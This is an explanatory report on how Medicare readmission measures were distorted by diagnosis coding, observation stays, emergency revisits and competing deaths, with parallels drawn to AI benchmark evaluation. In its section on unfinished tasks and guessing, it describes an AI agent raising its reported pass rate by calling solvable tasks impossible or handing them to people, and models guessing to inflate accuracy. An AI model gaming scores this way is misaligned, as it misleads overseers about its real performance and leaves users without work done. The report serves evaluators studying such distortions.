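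Patients could have become sicker over the seven years, but not suddenly enough to explain the jump in diagnoses between November 2010 and January 2011. A one-time coding effect and a gradual rise in severity could both have occurred.

The distinction matters most after 2014. From then until 2017, the unadjusted heart failure readmission rate stayed between 21.3% and 21.6%, while MedPAC found that risk-adjusted readmission rates continued to fall. Care was improving if patients were getting sicker, but it had stopped improving by this measure if hospitals were only recording more illnesses.

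### Recalculating the score under the old rules

An evaluator should publish the raw and adjusted scores together so readers can see how much of the gain depends on the adjustment. The raw score needs checking too. MedPAC first reported that unadjusted readmissions across all conditions had fallen from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.0% in 2016, but it had missed readmissions that occurred after the 2016 fiscal year ended. The corrected 2016 rate was 15.6%, which made the fall about a third smaller.

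The evaluator should then apply the old adjustment to the later years, using the same data fields and the same weight for each illness. For example, suppose the raw rate falls from 20% to 19%, and the overall mean and the original expected rate are both 20%. In the later period, the expected rate is 20.2% under the old recording rules and 21% under the new ones.

| Calculation | Rate | Change from the row above |
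|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 20.0% | |
| Later raw rate | 19.0% | −1.0 points |
| Later rate with the old adjustment | 18.8% | −0.2 |
| Later rate with the new adjustment | 18.1% | −0.7 |

The last figure alone would show an improvement of 1.9 points. Of these, 1.0 comes from the raw rate, 0.2 from greater illness that the old rules would also have picked up, and 0.7 from the new recording rules. Some of the 0.7 could reflect real illness that the old form had no room for, so that amount is in doubt but not proven to be an artifact.

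The result also depends on which codes the evaluator keeps. *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Ody and Cutler, 2019) describes a test by Tsugawa and colleagues, who tracked how often five important illnesses appeared before and after the form changed. Patients seemed to become sicker when all 24 secondary diagnoses were used, but healthier when eight were picked at random, because the random choice often dropped serious illnesses. Keeping the first eight worked best, since hospitals tend to start with the illnesses that best predict readmission. This supports the method that Ody and Cutler had used with their colleagues, though it could become less reliable over time if hospitals changed the order in which they listed illnesses.

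Finally, the evaluator should look for sudden changes on the dates when recording rules changed. Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, did this with nearly 48 million discharges from 2,850 hospitals. They fitted one curve to the data before January 1, 2011 and another to the data after, then measured the gap between the curves on that day. The average number of recorded conditions jumped by 17.7% for the diagnoses the HRRP targeted and by 17.9% for all others. They also tested for a jump in patients' ages, which a billing form cannot affect, and this test supported their result.

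The nearly equal jumps suggest that the form caused them, since an attempt to avoid readmission penalties should have affected the targeted diagnoses more. Medicare was also paying hospitals to adopt electronic health records. After hospitals qualified for these payments, recorded conditions per discharge rose by 0.195 for targeted diagnoses and fell by 0.016 for the others. Electronic records may have made it easier to document illness where doing so benefited hospitals financially, but this comparison cannot establish why hospitals recorded more.

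Sukul and colleagues also tested whether the additional codes contained real information. They used the C statistic, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who is readmitted than to one who is not, where 50% is no better than chance. Before the form changed, adding recorded conditions to their model raised the statistic from 60.9% to 64.7%. After the change, adding them raised it from 60.4% to 65.1%. The longer records therefore predicted readmission slightly better, which would be unlikely if hospitals had filled the new spaces with meaningless diagnoses. The change of form still made comparisons between years less reliable.

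### Length and test conditions in AI evaluations

AI scores can also change when the form of an answer or the test conditions change. Longer answers are a common example. If a grader gives credit for each useful point, a longer answer has more chances to earn credit.

This happened on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well AI systems handle clinicians' tasks (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). Raising a model's verbosity setting from low to medium added about 1,300 characters to its answers and 3.9 points to its unadjusted score. The benchmark's length penalty removed most of that gain. The model-comparison site LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* page treats the length-adjusted score as the standard one for comparing models.

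A penalty of 0.3 points for every additional 100 characters would cancel a gain of this size. It would also lower the score of a doctor's assistant that used those characters for a necessary drug warning, just as freezing the diagnosis codes can hide real illness. A length correction should therefore remove gains from padding but preserve gains from better answers. The HealthBench correction passed a test of this kind. Letting models reason for longer before answering raised scores by an average of 3.3 points, and the length adjustment suggested that the answers were better, not just longer.

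Style can have a much larger effect than length, as with the 57-point gain that Wahi traced to the judge's preferred vocabulary. A length penalty might not correct for this. An evaluator could ask experts to compare the substance of the old and new answers, or could rewrite both sets in the same style before grading them.

The computer a test runs on can also affect the score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined this in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*. It used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources, which is more than the usual gap between the leading models.

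ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the experiment, adds that Anthropic compared six setups. Raising resources to as much as three times the specified level mainly prevented spurious failures, such as those caused by a test machine running out of memory. Resources beyond that level helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before. In those cases, the agents' work improved because the computer was more powerful, not because the model was better.

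Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method as a correction. Its developers ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Agents now run out of time less often and cause fewer errors than in version 3.0. But the developers also repaired some tasks and removed others that had become too easy. A difference between a model's score on version 4.0 and an older model's score on version 3.0 therefore reflects changes to the test as well as the change of model.

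As with the hospital data, the evaluator can recalculate the results. Suppose an old model scored 60% under the old setup and a new model scores 66% under the new setup. If the old model scores 64% when the evaluator runs it under the new setup, the change of model accounts for only two of the six points. When only the grader has changed, the evaluator does not need to rerun the models, because the old grader can score the new answers.

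A two-point gain may still be chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at the software problems in the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between runs, exceeded 1.5 points even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a two-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. If the evaluator runs each model ten times and compares the averages, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.7 points, and a two-point gain becomes much harder to attribute to chance.

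## Counting the cases that fall outside the measure

Recalculating a score under its old rules can reveal a change in recording, but only among cases that the score still covers. A rate can also fall because some cases are no longer counted. With hospital readmissions, this happens mainly when hospitals record a stay as observation rather than as an inpatient admission, even though the patient may spend more than two nights in an ordinary ward under the same doctors as the inpatients.

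### How an observation stay drops out twice

A readmission consists of a first stay and a return, and Medicare counts it only if the hospital billed both as inpatient care. Suppose a man spends two nights in hospital with heart failure, goes home, and comes back ten days later for two more nights. The effect on the readmission rate depends on the billing:

| First stay | Return | Effect on the rate |
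|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | Inpatient | One first stay, one readmission |
| Inpatient | Observation | One first stay, no readmission |
| Observation | Inpatient | No readmission; the return may count as a new first stay |
| Observation | Observation | Neither stay appears |

If only the man's return is classed as an observation stay, he looks like a success, because his first stay remains in the denominator. If his first stay is classed as an observation stay, the 30-day window never starts, so the measure doesn't count his case.

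*The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations* (Sheehy, Kaiksow and colleagues, 2021) examined all traditional Medicare claims from January to November 2014 for heart failure, heart attack, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Patients returned to hospital within 30 days 876,033 times, and Medicare's method missed 155,553 of those returns, or 18%. Among the pairs of stays that involved observation, only the return was an observation stay in 53%, only the first stay was in 34%, and both were in 13%. Researchers who looked for observation only after inpatient stays would therefore miss 47% of these pairs.

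If the missing share were the same every year, the official rate would be too low but its trend would be about right. A growing share makes the trend misleading, and hospitals were using observation more each year.

### The fall in readmissions with observation stays restored

Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, counted the observation stays that the readmission measure leaves out. They used a 20% sample of Medicare claims, with 8,944,295 hospitalizations, and compared the months before the law (January 2009 to March 2010) with the first years of penalties (October 2012 to December 2015). About 16% of the hospitalizations were for the three conditions that the HRRP first targeted. The rest were for untargeted conditions whose readmission rates had moved in parallel with those of the targeted conditions before the law. The risk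 adjustment used only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, so the new billing form could not distort it.

They then calculated a difference-in-differences, which is the change for targeted conditions minus the change for untargeted ones. The table shows the results in percentage points. Its middle row comes from a separate analysis in the same paper, limited to patients whose first stay was inpatient.

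| Stays that count | Change, targeted | Change, untargeted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stays only (official definition) | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Observation stays also count as returns | −0.72 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| Observation stays also count as returns and as first stays | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

On the official definition, the targeted rate fell by 1.48 points, from 22.14% to 20.65%. With observation stays counted in both positions, it fell by 0.66 points, so 55% of the official improvement disappears.

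The program's estimated effect also disappears. Under the official definition, it is −0.35 points (95% confidence interval −0.59 to −0.11), which Sabbatini and colleagues translate into about 40,000 fewer hospitalizations a year. When observation stays are added back, it is +0.10 points (−0.14 to 0.33), so the data no longer show that targeted conditions improved more than the others.

In the middle row, counting observation stays only as returns halves the fall for targeted conditions but hardly changes the difference-in-differences estimate. That estimate disappears only when observation stays also count as first stays, mainly because the *untargeted* conditions then show a larger fall.

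The published figures show why. Before the law, untargeted patients came back after 19.37% of inpatient stays but only 13.82% of observation stays. Observation then grew from 14.1% to 21.3% of untargeted hospitalizations. Weighting the return rates by these shares gives a combined rate of 18.6% before the law and 17.8% afterwards. If observation had stayed at 14.1%, the later rate would have been 18.2%, so about half of the untargeted fall comes from the growing share of observation patients, who return less often. The same adjustment changes little for targeted conditions, because few of their stays were under observation. With both groups' observation shares held at their earlier levels, the difference-in-differences would be about −0.3.

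Whether to hold the shares constant depends on where the extra observation patients came from. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients and 20 return. If it bills 10 of the milder cases as observation instead, and one of those 10 returns, the inpatient rate rises to 19 in 90, or 21.1%, while the combined rate correctly stays at 20%. But if the 10 observation patients are additional people the emergency department used to send home, the combined rate falls to 21 in 110, or 19.1%, although care is no better.

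Some evidence suggests that many of the additional observation patients would once have been inpatients. The trade outlet Healthcare Dive reports an analysis of claims up to 2015 in which readmissions after observation stays rose from 10.9% to 14.8%, while those after inpatient stays fell from 17.8% to 15.5%. Observation patients were apparently getting sicker, as they would if hospitals were keeping patients under observation whom they would once have admitted. This supports the fully restored count, but it cannot show that every additional observation patient would once have been admitted. The finding that the fall is halved is therefore firmer than the finding that the program's effect disappears.

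Sabbatini and colleagues also compared hospitals subject to the HRRP with exempt ones. Readmission rates for the targeted conditions fell by about half a percentage point more at the exempt hospitals, whether or not observation stays were counted. This is a reason to doubt that the program reduced readmissions even under the official definition, although many exempt hospitals are of a different kind, such as small rural ones.

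### Why earlier studies found little substitution

In the best-known earlier study, Zuckerman and colleagues (2016) reached a more favorable conclusion. They followed 3,387 hospitals from October 2007 to May 2015. Readmissions for targeted conditions fell from 21.5% to 17.8%, while the share of patients who returned for observation rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. The researchers found no evidence that the increase in observation stays accounted for the drop in readmissions.

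They looked for observation stays only among return visits, so patients whose first stay was under observation were not in the data. That explains why they still saw a larger improvement for targeted conditions, as in the middle row of the table. When they combined readmissions and observation returns into one outcome, it fell after the law passed, and it fell more for targeted conditions.

They also asked whether observation rose faster after the law passed, and found no significant change. Observation returns for targeted conditions were rising by 0.020 points a month before the law and 0.025 afterwards. A steady rise cannot explain why readmissions began to fall faster in 2010, but it can still account for much of the total fall by 2015. Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016) compared the two totals in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a letter to the journal that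 had published the study. Readmissions had fallen by 3.7 points and observation had risen by 2.1. If every additional observation patient would otherwise have been readmitted, observation would explain 57% of the fall, close to the 55% from Sabbatini and colleagues.

Zuckerman and colleagues also argued that if hospitals were substituting observation for readmission, those with the largest increases in observation should have had the largest falls in readmissions. The correlation was only −0.03. But this comparison of April 2010 with October 2012 is a weak test, because the average hospital had just 25 targeted stays a month. An increase of two percentage points in observation would be half a patient, and chance variation on that scale could hide a real relationship.

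### Adding emergency visits

Patients can also return to the emergency department and go home the same day, and neither inpatient nor observation counts would include those visits. In *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions*, Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019) counted all three kinds of return after 3,038,740 inpatient stays for the three original conditions between January 2012 and September 2015.

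| Type of return | Monthly change per 100 discharges |
|---|---|
| Emergency visit, then home | +0.023 |
| Observation stay | +0.022 |
| Readmission | −0.023 |
| All returns | +0.023 |

Over the 45 months, that comes to about one fewer readmission per 100 discharges, but one more emergency visit and one more observation stay. Patients returned to hospital slightly more often while the official measure improved. If better discharge planning had caused the fall in readmissions, total returns should have fallen too.

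The study period begins almost two years after the law passed, so it misses the months when readmissions fell fastest. The study also has no comparison group, and emergency visits may have been rising for every kind of patient. The result does agree with the combined outcome of Zuckerman and colleagues, which fell between 2010 and 2012 and then began to rise slowly.

More emergency and observation care is not necessarily bad for patients. Some may have returned with milder problems that didn't need a hospital bed, but hospitals may also have become less willing to admit people who did need one. Observation can cost the patient more, because Medicare treats it as outpatient care and doesn't count the nights toward the three-night inpatient stay required before it will cover a nursing facility. The increase in observation was larger among non-white patients (0.029 stays a month per 100 discharges)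 than among white patients (0.021).

Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025) report more recent figures in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*. At one Milwaukee health system between 2015 and 2023, emergency visits made up 19.8% of returns and observation stays 7.5%, so the official measure would have missed more than a quarter of them. The paper does not break the figures down by year, so the trend there is unknown.

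### Did hospitals use observation to avoid penalties?

Medicare gave hospitals other reasons to use observation. Its recovery auditors, outside firms that look for improper payments, went nationwide in 2009. They often refused payment for short inpatient stays that they thought the hospital should have billed as outpatient care. In October 2013 Medicare added the two-midnight rule, under which a stay should generally be inpatient only if the doctor expects it to last past two midnights. Neither policy is specific to the HRRP's conditions.

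If hospitals were mainly responding to the readmission penalty, observation should have grown most for the targeted conditions. In the data from Sabbatini and colleagues, it rose from 2.3% to 4.4% of targeted hospitalizations and from 14.1% to 21.3% of untargeted ones. The untargeted increase was larger in percentage points (7.2 against 2.1), but the targeted increase was larger in proportion (91% against 51%). The starting rates were too different for a clear comparison.

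Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, used a more closely matched comparison group, limited to conditions for which observation made up less than 10% of stays before the law. Observation then rose from 2.2% to 4.0% for targeted conditions (1.8 points) and from 4.2% to 5.8% for the others (1.7 points). After penalties began, it grew 0.02 points a month faster for targeted conditions (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.04), or about half a point over two years. Penalized hospitals did not behave differently from the rest.

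Wright and colleagues conclude that audits and changes in medical care are more likely causes than the HRRP. They point out that auditors identified about $3.65 billion in overpayments in fiscal 2013, whereas readmission penalties came to $521 million in fiscal 2022. The gap is large, although the years differ. The two-midnight rule has less support as a cause, since they found no break in the trend when it began.

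Their other financial argument is weaker. Billing a stay as observation can reduce the payment by more than 75%, and Wright and colleagues compare this loss with an average penalty of only $217,000 per hospital. But a hospital deciding how to bill one returning patient would compare the lost payment with the penalty added by that one readmission. In MedPAC's example, a hospital has a $100,000 penalty for four readmissions more than expected, each paid at $10,000. Each one therefore adds $25,000 to the penalty, while billing it as observation would lose roughly $7,500. A hospital with an above-average readmission rate could save money this way, at least until it reached the average, but one already below the average would only lose money.

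Another test uses the 30-day limit. Only readmissions within 30 days can add to a penalty, so a hospital that used observation to escape penalties would have less reason to do so from day 31. Albritton, Belnap and Savitz (2017), in *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, examined 19,815 observation stays that followed heart failure admissions at 419 hospitals. Overall, the length of the stays did not jump at the limit. At hospitals without penalties, stays just before the limit were about an hour longer than stays just after it, but this result did not hold up in alternative models. A follow-up, *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018), looked for a shift of heart failure patients from readmission to observation at the same limit and found no evidence of one overall. These tests can only detect hospitals that treat returning patients differently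 before and after the limit, so they would miss a hospital that sent more of them to observation regardless of the day.

The evidence fits a general change in billing much better than a widespread scheme to avoid penalties. Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023), in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, go further and blame the measure itself, since hospitals were largely following Medicare's own rules when they used observation. But any part of the fall that came from moving returning patients to observation is still proxy gaming, even if the hospitals were concerned only about auditors.

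### Restoring the missing cases

To prevent this kind of error, an evaluator should define the full population before anyone decides which cases count. For heart failure, that could be everyone who comes to the emergency department with the condition, whether the hospital admits them, observes them or sends them home. Counting all of these patients would have shown where the extra observation patients came from. The evaluator then assigns every case to one outcome, checks that the outcomes add up to the original total, and recalculates the score with the excluded cases restored.

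Medicare already has a measure that does part of this, called *excess days in acute care*. It adds up the time patients spend in acute care in the 30 days after discharge, including all repeat visits (CMS, 2020). An emergency visit counts as half a day, an observation stay counts by the hour, rounded up to the next half-day, and each day of a readmission counts as one. A patient with one emergency visit, a 30-hour observation stay and a three-day readmission would have 0.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 5 days. The measure still starts from an inpatient stay, so it includes patients who return for observation but leaves out those whose first stay was for observation.

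Hospitals must report these acute-care days for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, but the results don't affect their payments. In a 2024 request for comment, *Advancing Patient Safety and Outcomes Across the Hospital Quality Programs*, CMS raised the possibility of linking such measures to payment because it was concerned about the growth in emergency and observation returns. Doing so would strengthen the incentive to prevent these returns, but the measures would no longer be held-out indicators. In its July 2026 rule, CMS kept the measures in the reporting program, extended them to Medicare Advantage patients and added one for diabetes.

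### Tasks that an AI system does not finish

An AI system can leave cases out of its score by abandoning a task, refusing it, handing it to a person or running out of time. Suppose a company gives the same 200 tasks to two versions of a coding agent and reports each version's pass rate on the tasks it completed.

| Result | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, passed the tests | 120 | 105 |
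| Completed, failed the tests | 30 | 15 |
| Reported as impossible | 25 | 45 |
| Refused | 10 | 15 |
| Handed to a person | 10 | 15 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Pass rate, completed tasks | 80% | 87.5% |
| Pass rate, all tasks | 60% | 52.5% |

The reported score rises by 7.5 points, but the new version solves 15 fewer tasks.

The pass rate for all tasks counts every unfinished task as a failure, which can be too harsh. An agent should refuse to write malware, and it may be right to leave a disputed refund to a person. If the agent had been right to leave every unfinished task, the old version would have handled 85% of the tasks properly and the new version 92.5%. The true figures lie between 60% and 85% for the old version and between 52.5% and 92.5% for the new one. These ranges overlap, so the company has to examine the unfinished tasks before it can say which version is better.

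It could begin with the tasks that the old version solved and the new version reported as impossible, because those were clearly possible. For tasks that neither version finished, it could ask an engineer to attempt a random sample. It should also count the time people spend on tasks the agent hands over, since an agent that hands over every difficult case can score well by leaving the work to people.

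### Unanswered questions and guessing

Tests of factual knowledge can create the opposite problem. Many count only the share of correct answers, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, and a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

Suppose three models take a test of ten questions. Model A answers six correctly and responds "I don't know" to the other four. Model B answers the same six correctly, guesses on the other four and gets one of those right. Model C answers only the question for which its confidence is highest.

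| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, answered questions | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% | 100% | 6 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10% | 100% | 1 |

B ranks first on ordinary accuracy, although it can reliably answer no more questions than A and gives three false answers. C ties with A on accuracy over answered questions, because that measure leaves out the nine questions C left unanswered, just as the readmission rate leaves out observation patients. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones puts A first.

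The deduction for a wrong answer determines when a guess is worthwhile. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses p points, and the model has a probability c of being right, a guess earns c − p(1 − c) points on average, which is positive only when c is greater than p/(1 + p). With no deduction, any chance of being right justifies a guess. With a deduction of one point, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with a deduction of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure.

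Evaluators can also measure guessing directly. They take the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculate the share on which it gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer. That share is zero of four for model A and three of three for model B. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reports it as the "hallucination rate" on its AA-Omniscience test. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

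A model that knows little can still have a low rate, since model C would score 0%. The rate is useful alongside accuracy because it separates models with the same accuracy. If two models each answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, one with a guessing rate of 59% would give about 30 false answers, and one with a rate of 4% would give two.

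## The disputed effect of the penalty on deaths

Counts of observation stays and emergency visits show how often patients came back to hospital, but not what happened to those who didn't. Many had recovered, but some may have died without the hospital care they needed. Deaths are therefore the most important check on the readmission penalty. They are also the most disputed, because research teams using much the same Medicare records have reached opposite conclusions.

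### How a death can improve the readmission rate

Statisticians call death a *competing event* for readmission, because a patient who has died can't be readmitted. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 heart failure patients and readmits 220 of them within 30 days. If it instead turned away 20 of those 220, its readmission rate would fall from 22% to 20%, whether all 20 survived or five of them died at home. For this reason, Fonarow, Konstam and Yancy (2017), in *The Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Is Associated With Fewer Readmissions, More Deaths*, argue that the rate measures hospital use, not quality of care.

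Extra deaths alone could not have produced most of the fall in readmissions. One more death per 100 patients removes at most one readmission per 100, and heart failure readmissions fell by 2.2 per 100 between 2010 and 2016. The concern is that some of the methods hospitals used to lower readmissions also increased deaths.

Researchers raised this concern before they had the data to test it properly. In 2014, *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization* described it as the most serious worry about judging hospitals by readmissions. The median hospital death rate for heart failure had already risen by 0.2 points over a three-year reporting period, while the rates for heart attack and pneumonia had fallen or held steady.

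### The case for harm

In an early study published in 2018, Ankur Gupta and colleagues followed about 115,000 Medicare patients in the American Heart Association's heart failure registry from 2006 to 2014, and reported that deaths after discharge rose as the program took effect. The registry holds clinical details that billing records lack, so the researchers could adjust more closely for how sick the patients were. Ankur Gupta is not the economist Atul Gupta, who published a separate study of the program in 2021.

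However, the registry may not represent the country. *Post-discharge acute care and outcomes following readmission reduction initiatives* (Khera, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that each of its roughly 500 hospitals contributed an average of only two heart failure admissions a month, and that trends in the registry did not match national ones. MedPAC adds that the registry study did not look at deaths in hospital.

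Fonarow and colleagues made the case with national figures from a 2017 study by Kumar Dharmarajan and colleagues. Between 2008 and 2014, adjusted heart failure readmissions fell from 23.5% to 21.4%, while deaths within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.9% to 9.2%. Fonarow and colleagues calculated that 5,008 fewer patients would have died in 2014 if the death rate had stayed at its 2008 level. But the rate had already risen to 8.1% in 2009, before Congress passed the law, and it kept rising at about the same pace. They therefore counted a rise that began before the program as an effect of it.

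Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues accounted for the earlier rise in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2018). They divided 8.3 million hospitalizations between April 2005 and March 2015 into four 30-month periods, two before the law and two after. They weighted the patients so that each period had a similar mix of recorded characteristics, then measured the change in the death rate from one period to the next. The table shows the changes in the rate of death within 30 days of discharge, in percentage points.

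| Condition | Between the two periods before the law | After the law | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 |

For heart failure and pneumonia, both later increases were significantly larger than the increase before the law. Each period had about 800,000 heart failure hospitalizations, so the extra 0.22 percentage points after the law amount to roughly 1,800 deaths. Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, put the total for heart failure and pneumonia at 10,000 deaths over five years if the program was responsible. The estimate appears in IDSE's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018), which reprints much of the paper.

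Wadhera and colleagues also separated deaths by whether the patient had been readmitted. After the law, heart failure deaths without a readmission rose by 0.26 points more than before, which accounts for all of the extra increase in heart failure deaths. Hospitals turning away people who needed a bed would produce this pattern. Fewer readmissions would cause some increase anyway, because some patients who would have died after a readmission would die without one. But that alone would not change the total number of deaths, and here the total rose too. The pneumonia results fit less well, because 0.11 of the extra 0.40 points after penalties began came from patients whom hospitals had readmitted.

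The incentives make harm plausible. Medicare rewarded low death rates through a separate program, but according to the discussion that IDSE reprints, the incentive to reduce readmissions was up to 10 to 15 times as large. A hospital with a limited budget for improvement had good reason to spend it on readmissions.

### The case against harm

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) examined 9.2 million hospitalizations from 2006 to 2014. It calculated an adjusted death rate for each month and fitted a line whose slope could change in April 2010, just after the law passed, and in October 2012, when penalties began. If the program had caused deaths, the line should have turned upward at one of those dates. The table gives the line's slope for deaths within 30 days of discharge, in percentage points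 a month.

| Condition | Before the law | After the law | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.004 | +0.010 | +0.006 |
| Pneumonia | +0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Heart attack | +0.002 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

None of the changes in the death trends was statistically significant. Heart failure deaths had been rising since 2007, three years before the law. Readmission trends, by contrast, changed sharply in April 2010. For heart failure, the readmission slope went from almost zero to −0.085 points a month.

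For heart failure, the absence of a significant bend is weaker evidence against an increase in deaths than it sounds. The slope more than doubled after the law, and the 95% confidence interval for the change, −0.002 to +0.015, barely includes zero. The extra 0.22 points that Wadhera and colleagues found would require a change of about 0.015, which is at the edge of that interval. Khera and colleagues therefore came close to finding a significant increase and could not clearly rule out one of that size.

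Two years later, Khera and colleagues tested one way the penalty might cause deaths. If emergency departments were sending patients home or keeping them under observation when they needed admission, deaths among those patients should have risen. They used records from 2008 to 2016 and grouped patients by the care they received in the 30 days after discharge.

| Care after discharge for heart failure | Died within 30 days |
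|---|---|
| Readmission | 13.2% |
| Observation stay, no readmission | 4.5% |
| Emergency visit only | 9.7% |
| None of these | 7.2% |

The trend in death rates among observation and emergency patients did not change at either date, and these patients accounted for fewer than one in ten deaths. The rise in heart failure deaths was concentrated among people who had received no acute care. These findings are good evidence that emergency departments did not turn away dying patients, but they do not rule out harm to patients who never reached the emergency department, for instance because a nurse on the telephone advised them to wait. Four of the five researchers worked under contract with CMS on its performance measures, though Medicare had no part in the study.

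Dharmarajan and colleagues compared hospitals and found that those with larger falls in readmissions tended to have slightly better trends in deaths, with a correlation of about 0.07 for heart failure. MedPAC found a similar slight relationship. Fonarow and colleagues object that such a correlation can miss harm that affects every hospital. Suppose one hospital cuts readmissions by three percentage points and its death rate rises by 0.4 points, while another cuts them by one point and its death rate rises by 0.6. The first hospital has the better trend in deaths, but the death rate rose at both.

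In *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2019) compared hospitals that Medicare penalized in the program's first year with hospitals it did not. They projected the trend in deaths from January 2007 to March 2010 forward and compared it with deaths after penalties began. Among white heart failure patients, deaths were 0.71 points above the projection at penalized hospitals and 0.55 points above it at the others. The second figure was not statistically significant, but it is close to the first. An earlier study by the same group also found nearly identical trends in heart failure deaths at the two kinds of hospital, although readmissions fell much more at the penalized ones. If avoiding readmissions was killing patients, deaths should have risen more where readmissions fell more. The comparison is imperfect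 because the hospitals that were not penalized had also faced the threat of a penalty.

MedPAC counted deaths in hospital and after discharge together. Between 2010 and 2016, the unadjusted death rate rose for heart failure but fell for heart attack and pneumonia. On average, it fell for the conditions in the program and rose for those outside it. This average is weak evidence about heart failure, because large improvements in other conditions can outweigh a worsening in one. After risk adjustment, the death rate fell for all three original conditions, and MedPAC found no compelling evidence of harm. The adjusted result depends on how much of the increase in recorded illness was real, which MedPAC could not determine.

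### Whether the method of comparison explains the disagreement

Khera and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the method of Wadhera and colleagues, who compared whole periods and ignored the trend within each one. Readers can check this by converting the monthly slopes from the 2018 study into changes between 30-month periods. If the slope is *a* before the law and *b* after it, the average death rate changes by 30*a* between the two periods before the law and by 15(*a* + *b*) between the last period before it and the first period after it.

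For heart failure, the slopes give increases of 0.12, 0.21 and 0.24 points. These follow the pattern Wadhera and colleagues found but are a little under half the size. For pneumonia, the slopes give increases of 0.15, 0.06 and 0.05 points, while Wadhera and colleagues found 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44. The pneumonia results disagree even when both are expressed the same way, so the choice between periods and slopes cannot explain the difference.

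The results of all three national studies can also be expressed using Huckfeldt and colleagues' measure, which is the difference between the death rate in the penalty period and the rate projected from the earlier trend.

| Study | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Wadhera and colleagues | +0.47 points | +0.62 points |
| Huckfeldt and colleagues, white patients | +0.67 | +0.05 |
| Huckfeldt and colleagues, black patients | +0.30 | −0.48 |
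| Khera and colleagues | +0.21 | −0.19 |

All the heart failure estimates show an increase in deaths, though the one for black patients could easily be due to chance. The apparent contradiction over heart failure therefore arises partly because only some of the estimates were statistically significant. The pneumonia estimates differ even on whether deaths rose or fell.

The starting date of the baseline also matters. Khera and colleagues found that heart failure deaths turned upward around 2007, in the middle of the baseline period used by Wadhera and colleagues. If the death rate was level until January 2007 and then rose by 0.007 points a month, with no change when the law passed, the method of Wadhera and colleagues would show an increase of 0.16 points before the law and 0.21 after it, a false acceleration of 0.05 points. If the rate was instead falling by 0.013 points a month before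 2007, as the central estimate for 2006 suggests, the false acceleration would be 0.15 points, about two-thirds of what they reported. But Huckfeldt and colleagues started their baseline in 2007 and still found a large excess among white patients, so the 2007 upturn cannot be the whole explanation.

### Counting from discharge or from admission

A death rate counted from discharge can rise because patients leave hospital sooner. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients die in hospital and 80 of the remaining 960 die within a month of leaving, a rate of 8.3%. If ten of the 40 go home or to a hospice instead and die within a month, the rate rises to 90 of 970, or 9.3%, although the total is still 120 deaths.

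In the 2018 data from Khera and colleagues, unadjusted pneumonia deaths in hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0% between 2006 and 2014, while deaths after discharge rose from 7.6% to 8.6%. The share of pneumonia patients who died at either stage stayed at about 13.2%, and their hospital stays became shorter. For heart failure, deaths in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5%, but deaths after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%, so the fall in hospital deaths offset less than half of the rise after discharge. The length of heart failure stays hardly changed.

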